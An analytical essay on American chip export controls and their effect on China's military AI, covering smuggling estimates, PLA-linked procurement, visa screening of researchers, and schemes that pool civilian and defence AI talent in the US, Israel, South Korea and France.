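BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations instead of goods. A seller needs a licence to supply a listed organisation with items covered by American export rules, including many that other buyers in the same area can get without one. For example, Nvidia offers its DGX Spark desktop computer on its Chinese website, but a seller needs a licence to supply one to the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which has been on the list since 2021. Because the list binds sellers, a Chinese university that buys from a Chinese reseller faces little legal risk in American courts.

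The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" is often called the 1260H list, after the section of a 2021 defence law that created it. It does not restrict exports to the companies it names. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with them directly, and from June 2027 it will also be unable to buy their products through other contractors. The list grew from about 130 organisations to 188 in June 2026, when the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). The Pentagon's stated reason was that all three are affiliated with China's industry ministry. It also added the robot maker Unitree, which had received state help as a promising small company.

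Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label (Liu, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, 2026), and Alibaba has threatened to sue (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026). China's embassy accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security. The companies are right to question the reasoning, since almost any large Chinese technology company has dealings with that ministry. Better evidence was available for Alibaba and Unitree, whose products PLA units have requested by name.

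The American government has also been inconsistent about Alibaba. The Pentagon calls it a military company, yet the Commerce Department approved it to buy H200s under a policy that excludes military users. The two departments apply different legal definitions, so both decisions may be lawful, but a foreign supplier can learn very little from them about whether Alibaba is safe to deal with.

Small vendors are harder to list. In CSET's procurement data, organisations that won PLA contracts outnumber those on the Pentagon's list by more than eight to one. Many of these contractors are tiny, and the owner of a blacklisted reseller can register another company. Listing still makes sense for organisations that are hard to replace, such as large laboratories or chip makers, but it does much less about a firm that has little beyond a bid for one small contract.

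### Chips that arrived anyway

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China legally at first, partly because of China's own government. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In August China allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but required the companies to keep most of the chips the US had approved for them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

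Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The low number of legal imports in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that American controls worked.

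Smuggling goes unrecorded, so estimates of illegal imports vary. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs figures for the same years. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Some of the gap could come from goods that travelled through a third country. Even if the whole gap was smuggled AI servers, at about $40,000 a chip it would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a fifth of the estimate Tavenner cites.

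*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That figure measures how much the controls missed, including rentals that were lawful at the time. The smuggling also suggests that the controls kept some chips out, since buyers would have little reason to use smugglers if they could get enough chips openly.

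The best evidence about military users comes from Chinese procurement records. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, has been on the Entity List since 2001, and BIS has normally refused licences for it since 2019. It obtained these chips anyway:

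| When | What the university got | Price in yuan | Stated user or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Two seven-month rentals of eight H200s each | 441,700 and 441,000 | Cybersecurity school, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| April | Computing on at least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |
| October | Two H200s | 874,700 (about $123,000) | Management school |

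If the cybersecurity school used its rented chips day and night, it paid about 11 yuan ($1.50) an hour per chip. Few laboratories would find that too expensive. Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, bought four A800s in April for 489,000 yuan.

Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found a similar award from June, worth $22,000, for RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark computers. The notice does not specify whether the cards were the restricted version or the one Nvidia made for China, though the centre's listing should have stopped an unlicensed sale of either. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies university purchases as one of three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China; another is shipment through South-East Asia.

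These records show that the Entity List failed to stop some purchases. They don't show what share of attempts succeeded, because an organisation that looked for chips and found none would leave no award notice. They also don't show that the chips were put to military use. Engineers use fluid-dynamics simulations to design missiles, but also pumps and ventilation. The management school's purchase may well have been for management research.

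Regulators could catch more smuggling by checking where chips are. A chip would answer timed messages from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply would prove that the chip was nearby. This might reveal that a chip sold to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur was in Shenzhen, but it would not reveal who was using it.

### Whether the PLA was slowed

A blocked shipment slows an army only if the army needed those chips, directly or through its suppliers, and could not find a substitute in time. The evidence that these conditions hold is much stronger for China's AI companies than for its armed forces. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports analysts' view that China's government let companies buy some H200 chips to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The government wants to stop relying on American chips, so it is unlikely to have allowed these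 purchases if its companies had enough Chinese ones.

The shortage probably affects the PLA less. Its typical AI contract is for adapting an existing model, and a server with eight H200s can do much of this work. Such a server has about 1% of the processing power needed to trigger the new remote-access rule. BIS set that threshold to catch companies that train the largest models, so a foreign data centre could rent a few chips to a small PLA contractor and stay far below it.

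The chip controls could still slow the PLA indirectly, by holding back the Chinese models it downloads. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) finds a larger gap in cybersecurity, which matters more to an army than most benchmarks. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

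Nobody knows what these gaps would have been without controls. Chinese developers might have drawn level or taken the lead. But a three-month delay is short compared with the time most armed forces take to test a system and train people to use it. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which benchmark scores don't measure. That limit could matter a great deal in a war, but less to a unit that wants help with translation.

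Open-weight models also weaken the controls, because people in other countries can download them without a shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models, but not open-weight ones. The Bureau removed that control in November 2026. Restricting American open-weight models now would achieve little against China, which has a better one. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models.

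Critics also argue that the controls push China's military suppliers towards domestic chips, which American officials cannot withhold or trace. There is some evidence of this. Although Reuters' 2025 search of PLA documents found continuing demand for restricted Nvidia chips, Cheung, the Jamestown researcher, noticed more contractors claiming to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of China's AI accelerator market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

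This objection is weaker after the events of 2026, when the United States offered China better chips and China's government limited purchases to protect its own industry. Selling more would therefore probably not have kept the PLA's suppliers dependent on Nvidia for long. Earlier controls may have made China more determined to produce its own chips, although it was subsidising chip makers well before 2022. China may learn to replace American chips, as India's space engineers replaced the parts they were refused. Advanced chips are much harder to make than those parts, but China has far more money to spend than India had, so the controls are probably only delaying China, and nobody can predict for how long.

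### Deemed exports

Under the American "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An employer first checks whether the technology is on the control list, then looks up the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The employer needs a licence to share the technology if sending it to that country would require one. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

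The deemed export rule leaves out most academic work on AI. It doesn't apply to published information or to fundamental research, meaning research that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish. BIS also exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement in its October 2022 chip controls. Nvidia therefore didn't need a licence under those controls to let a Chinese engineer work on a chip that it could not send to China. American chip companies employ many such engineers, and losing them could have done more damage than the leaks that a licence requirement would have prevented.

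Counting refused licences would not measure the rule's effect, because an employer who expects a long wait can hire somebody else instead of applying. The rule is also weak once an engineer returns to their home country, where passing on controlled designs would still be illegal but hard to detect.

### Proclamation 10043

The United States also screens researchers before they arrive. President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese nationals from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to an institution that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Past or present study, employment, research and funding all count as ties. The proclamation does not cover undergraduates, and it stays in force until a president ends it. The government has not published a full list of the institutions, so a student may learn only at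 the visa interview that their ties disqualify them.

The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months and refused nearly 2,000 applicants in the 2021 financial year. CSET researchers estimated in 2021 that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16–27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate courses in science and technology. The lower number of refusals doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because the pandemic had cut applications and some students probably did not bother to apply.

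The pandemic, rising costs and worsening US–China relations probably reduced Chinese student numbers in the United States more than the proclamation did. According to the Institute of International Education, Chinese graduate students fell from about 137,000 in 2019–20 to 123,000 in 2023–24, or 10%. Chinese undergraduates, whom the proclamation exempts, fell from about 148,000 to 88,000, or 41%. The proclamation may still have held graduate numbers down.

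*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, examines a period before the proclamation. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not appear to suffer. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2–6% less productive where anti-Chinese feeling had grown. The proclamation can't have caused these changes, but they suggest that a hostile climate can harm the host country more than it harms China.

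The United States also loses people who would have stayed. CSET found that about 90% of Chinese nationals who completed American science and technology doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in 2017. Graduates of the Seven Sons may be more likely to return to China, but if even half of them would have stayed, many refusals kept an engineer in China who would otherwise have worked for an American employer.

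Screening researchers by institution produces errors in both directions. It can exclude a Beihang graduate who studied medical imaging, and miss someone from East China Normal University, which won PLA contracts despite a "low risk" rating. The practical argument for it is that a visa officer can verify a diploma in minutes but can't verify an intention, and that Beihang graduates are more likely than most to know people in the missile industry. That justifies examining their applications more closely, a milder measure than an automatic ban.

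### Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Britain screens individual applicants more closely. Since 2007, most foreigners seeking postgraduate study in certain sensitive subjects have needed a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before applying for a visa. The scheme exempts citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and several other countries.

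The university tells the applicant that the course or research needs clearance. The applicant then sends the Foreign Office a description of the work and details of past study, employment, publications, referees and funding. Officials decide whether the knowledge could help a foreign weapons programme. A certificate covers one course or project at one institution, so someone who moves to another usually has to apply again.

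ATAS originally covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to carry them. The government added advanced conventional military technology in October 2020 and extended the scheme to visiting and employed researchers in May 2021. Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures obtained by The Guardian. Much of the increase must reflect the wider scope. Calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of applications each year.

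ATAS can distinguish between two graduates of the same university, which an institutional ban can't. But officials have to judge largely from a CV, where a military university is the easiest warning sign to spot. They also assess only the proposed work, not what the student might do with the same methods later.

Researchers would have to follow the people Britain turned away to learn whether refusals slow a foreign army. Some will have studied the same subject in another country. Others may have stayed in China and taken a job at a defence institute, in which case the PLA gained an engineer sooner, though one without British training.

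## National AI strategies that pool talent

Visa rules don't restrict most of the engineers that a national AI strategy trains, because they are citizens and can usually take a defence job whenever they like. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the AI researcher Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that a general-purpose technology strengthens a military mainly through a broad civilian base of skills and industry. Their argument is a reason to think that these engineers matter more to an army than any particular model or chip.

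### The electricity case

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads to many kinds of work, and brings its full benefits only when people change other things to suit it. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange production around electric motors. Ding and Dafoe expect such a technology to help armies through many modest applications and more productive factories, and they expect both effects to take decades.

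Electricity gave armies searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns, rather than the electric shells and rays of destruction that popular writers predicted in the 1880s and 1890s. The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Skilled people were also hard to keep. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

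Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry made the difference. The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidised companies and developed electric mines good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. When Germany defeated Russia at Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read its marching orders. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, so general backwardness can't explain the whole gap in electrification.

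The evidence covers one technology and, in the main test, two countries, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. The submarine comparison is also less precise than it seems. They note that British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic while one class of Russian submarine sank eight, but the Baltic was Russia's home sea and a minor theatre for the Royal Navy.

The timetable may be the weakest part of Ding and Dafoe's argument. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s. But PLA units were asking for tools built on DeepSeek's models within months of their release. Early purchases are not widespread adoption, as Ding and Dafoe could point out, but an army can download a model without rewiring its ships, as electricity required. A model can also do some of an engineer's work, which electricity never could,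 so an army with good models might need fewer engineers.

Horowitz (2018), by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that if commercial companies keep driving AI forward, it will probably spread quickly to militaries around the world and narrow the gaps between them. Open-weight models support his argument, but only for the software itself. Ding and Dafoe have the better case on adapting that software. This work takes people, and most of the PLA's small contracts pay for it.

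If Ding and Dafoe are right, even a strategy with no defence content adds to military potential, because an army could hire a programmer trained for hospitals. A government can't remove that potential without giving up the civilian benefit. But they stress that an army also needs links to the civilian base to draw on that potential. Talent pooling, in which civilian and defence bodies share the same skilled people, deliberately creates those links.

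### Terms of service

The American terms below come from the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), Computer Weekly's *Silicon Valley execs sworn in to US Army reserves specialist unit* and the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026). Talpiot's terms come from the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Nurturing Future Generations*.

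| Scheme | People | Employer | Length | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment 201, United States | 7 executives | Their own companies, plus the Army Reserve | About 120 hours a year | Recusal, financial disclosure, legal review of each task |
| Tech Force, United States | About 500; first goal 1,000 | The agency that hires them | Two years, at most four | No work on matters that affect their own finances or outside employer |
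| Talpiot, Israel | 50 recruits a year | The armed forces or defence ministry | Nine years, including three of training | Full-time service, so normally no outside employer |
| Science and technology officers, South Korea | About 25 a year at first | The armed forces | Three years after a degree | Full-time service, as in Talpiot |
| AMIAD, France's defence AI agency | Planned staff of about 300 | The defence ministry | Ordinary jobs | Limits of up to three years on joining companies they dealt with |

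### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and three more joined a year later. None had to give up a civilian job. The navy has since begun recruiting commercial technology experts too (Jamison, 2026, *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts*).

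The army wrote most of the unit's rules after it swore in the first members. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not withdraw from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. The army's spokesman said only that they would not make purchasing decisions. An official told Defense One (2025) that each member would work out individually how the army would supervise them. One critical letter quoted by MeriTalk warned that members might use non-public information to benefit their employers.

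By June 2026 the army required recusal and confidential financial disclosure, and had lawyers review each task, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). These rules are much better, but they keep Palantir's Shyam Sankar away from the subject he knows best. Alex Miller, the army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar could not deal with any AI programme as a reservist and had instead been helpful on managing talent.

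The army says the first four influenced its work on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defence against drones, but gives no details. Miller adds that they helped to place software developers in combat units and to apply ideas from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. These claims all come from the army. The four each had to serve 120 hours in the first year, a total of 480 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job. Anything they achieved must therefore have come mostly from their rank and contacts, which also worry their critics.

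### One pool for every department

Detachment 201 takes people from companies, whereas Tech Force is closer to an AI adoption programme that also supplies staff to defence. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, launched Tech Force in December 2025 and recruits engineers for the Treasury, the health department, the Department of War and many other agencies. The agency that appoints an engineer decides what they work on.

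Tech Force hiring was slow at first. About 60 people had started by June 2026 and about 500, half the original goal, by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That total doesn't show how many work on defence.

OPM has also added a defence track called War Force. According to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, the engineers will work "down to the unit level" to make the military more lethal. They can earn up to $197,200 a year, MeriTalk reports. The tracks overlap. The notice for one Tech Force post, USAJOBS's *Mission Engineer*, is addressed to people who want to work for the Department of War, but allows other agencies to hire from the same applicants.

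Tech Force has probably only partly offset the Pentagon's loss of technical staff so far. Defense News' *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers* reports that the Pentagon had lost more than 24,000 technical employees by the end of the 2025 financial year, including some 7,600 in IT. If Tech Force reached its goal of 1,000 people and sent them all to the Pentagon, it would replace about 13% of those IT staff. OPM says the Department of War presented a case study of the programme's work at a White House meeting, but gives no figures.

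Tech Force also borrows managers from about 30 companies, including Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. In March 2026 the Justice Department decided that managers on leave from such a company could keep shares they had not yet fully earned, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The department assumed they would stay out of any matter affecting their company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, said that advising the government on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" at that time. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told Fortune (2026) that his agency would introduce safeguards.

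Conflict-of-interest rules limit who profits from a decision, but they have little effect on the transfer of expertise from civilian to military work. An engineer who owns no shares can move from writing hospital software to writing targeting software without breaking these rules.

The biggest transfer of talent to defence may come when the fellowships end. Kupor expects many fellows to move to private companies after two years, according to OPM. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) reports that the partner companies will take part in a job fair for them. A fellow from the Treasury could meet Anduril recruiters at the fair and start work on drones, and the programme's conflict rules would not treat this as a loan to defence.

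### Training soldiers first

Israel's Talpiot programme works in the opposite direction, with civilian companies benefiting from talent the military has trained. Since 1979 the armed forces have selected gifted teenagers, put them through a science degree and kept them for six more years of service.

The evidence is better for that later benefit than for the military one. A study by Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford found that about 25% of graduates became entrepreneurs and about 9% became professors. Some 3% founded a company worth more than $1 billion, five times the rate among graduates of Stanford's business school. Globes' *Study*, which published the results in April 2026, also reports that more than 80 graduates reached the rank of colonel. These teenagers might have done very well without Talpiot, so the figures don't measure what the training added.

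Brigadier General Benny Aminov, who heads military research and development at the defence ministry, conceded that nobody had studied the programme's effect on defence, but pointed to the three or four Israel Defense Prizes a year that its graduates share in. The ministry said that about 10% of the programme's 850 graduates had received prestigious security awards by 2013. These awards are reasonable evidence of good work, though the defence establishment gives them to its own people.

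Israel can also call its technologists back to military service. It mobilised several hundred thousand reservists after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Some came from Google, Meta and Microsoft and helped build a large language model for Unit 8200, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google said the work its employees did as reservists was "not connected" to the company.

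This is the most concrete product of these arrangements, though the army would not say how it guards against errors and bias in such models. It also shows a limit on suppliers' power, because Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's cloud storage but could not withdraw its engineers' knowledge.

South Korea modelled its science and technology officer programme on Talpiot, and most of the officers serve at the Agency for Defense Development. A much larger scheme takes talent away from the army by letting more than 2,000 science graduates a year do three years of research at approved companies and institutes, many of them civilian, instead of ordinary military service. AI companies can use the scheme to employ engineers who might otherwise have spent about eighteen months as conscripts.

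France's defence ministry created a separate AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year, and put a former Google engineer, Bertrand Rondepierre, in charge. AMIAD has to recruit in the same market as other employers, so civilian skills still reach it, but the people who join openly choose to work for the defence ministry.

### An invented example

A hypothetical civilian scheme trains 1,000 engineers and formally lends 30 of them to the defence ministry. Each year, 8% of those still in the scheme leave for defence jobs. No government publishes real figures of this kind.

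In the first year 80 engineers leave. In the second year 8% of the remaining 920 leave, which is about 74, so the two-year total is about 154. After *t* years, the total is 1,000 × (1 − 0.92^*t*).

| | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Left for defence jobs | 154 | 341 |
| Formally lent | 30 | 30 |
| Loans as a share of all moves | 16% | 8% |

A rule on formal loans would therefore miss most of the movement, and the share it covers would shrink every year. Its coverage is somewhat better when measured by work done instead of people. Thirty engineers lent for the full two years do 60 years of defence work, while the leavers, most of whom start later, do about 157, so the loans make up 28% of the total.

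The figure of 154 moves also overstates the scheme's contribution. If 5% of similar engineers would have joined defence employers each year without the scheme, about 98 would have gone anyway, and the scheme accounts for the other 56. A real evaluation would need a comparison group to estimate this, and none of the schemes described here has published such a comparison for defence.

### Design choices

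Governments have several options for limiting or at least monitoring this movement, some already in use and others still only ideas.

| Choice | Has anyone tried it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate employers | Yes, in France, and in India's space and missile programmes | Two bodies compete for the same scarce people |
| Consent to defence work | Partly: War Force applicants choose a defence post | Gaps in staffing if many refuse |
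| Cooling-off period | Yes for officials joining companies they dealt with; only an idea for engineers leaving a civilian AI scheme | Fewer applicants, and hardship for junior staff |
| Logged access to shared computing | Partly: the EU's planned AI gigafactories must report how their public share is used | The log itself could reveal military projects |
| Conditions on grants | Yes, as civil clauses | Disputes over what counts as military |
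| Public reporting of moves to defence | Only an idea | Years of follow-up, with gaps where jobs are secret |

If the civilian and military programmes had separate employers, the 30 people on loan would have to resign to move between them. This would make the moves visible but wouldn't prevent them. Kalam changed employers within the Indian government, and Fedorov's team did the same within Ukraine's.

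Requiring engineers' consent to transfers would let someone who joined to improve clinics refuse to move to a missile project without losing pay or promotion. It would not help a foreign supplier who objects to the transfer, because the engineers who agree will take their knowledge with them. Junior staff may also feel pressure to consent, since a young person on a fellowship who hopes for a permanent post may find it hard to refuse a project that a minister favours.

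Only a cooling-off period would directly delay the 154. If it lasted one year and nobody changed their plans, 80 of them would have started defence work by the end of the second year and 74 would still be waiting. But existing cooling-off rules have a narrower purpose. France's rules stop officials from rewarding a company and then joining it, a concern that does not arise when an engineer who built a hospital chatbot joins Anduril. Barring that engineer from a lawful job for a year would be hard to justify, and many good candidates would go elsewhere.

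Logs are better for tracking computing than for tracking people. A shared data centre could record the project, the paying customer and the chip-hours for every job, and let the funder's auditors read the record. The auditors could then see if a missile laboratory was using hours meant for climate research, but they would have to inspect the work itself to find out whether a civilian account was running a military simulation.

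Grant conditions can require a company to report defence contracts for some years after the funding ends. This would be less restrictive than a civil clause and would cover some later uses that Horizon Europe's rule does not. A company could still avoid reporting by selling the technology to somebody else.

Public reporting is probably the most useful of the six measures for the effort it takes, although it does not prevent anything. A scheme could ask former members each year what kind of employer they work for, then publish totals large enough that no individual could be identified. Talpiot's managers have had more than forty years to collect similar information about defence, but they know far more about the billion-dollar companies linked to the programme.

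### Sharing or separating

The first argument for pooling talent is that it saves money. Armies have long struggled to match civilian wages for technical staff, and sharing staff costs a government less than having its army and health ministry bid against each other for them. Kupor notes that the American government relies heavily on contractors for modern software. Engineers on the public payroll can at least tell a minister when a contractor's product is poor.

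War strengthens the case for pooling talent. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that in an Indo-Pacific conflict the United States would need many more people like the members of Detachment 201. Ukraine did not have time to build a defence technology service from nothing, so it used its civilian technology service. A country that expects to be attacked would be reckless to keep its best engineers out of its defence on principle.

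Critics of pooling worry about judgement as well as money. The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend told Computer Weekly that military AI is harder to assess critically when executives of the companies that make it hold senior ranks. The political theorist Elke Schwarz objected that these officers would not risk their lives as other soldiers do. The army had said it would not send them to war, but Miller described them in 2026 as "deployable assets". Goodfriend's point seems more serious, and it applies equally to a civilian AI institute whose staff expect their next job to be in defence.

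Civilian services can also lose skilled engineers. If the defence ministry offers the most interesting problems or the fastest promotion, the engineers who remain on hospital software may be those it did not want. Pooling could instead direct talent to civilian work, as South Korea's research service does, but only if somebody protects the share of engineers assigned to that work in a crisis.

Pooling can harm even people who never do defence work. American visa rules already shut out some Chinese graduates, such as those of the Seven Sons, whatever they studied. Other governments could likewise refuse to train a pooled programme's members or supply chips to its laboratories. India's space agency distanced itself from missile work partly to avoid such restrictions. A country that depends on foreign laboratories and suppliers therefore has a practical reason to separate civilian and defence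 staff, even if its government has no objection to military work.
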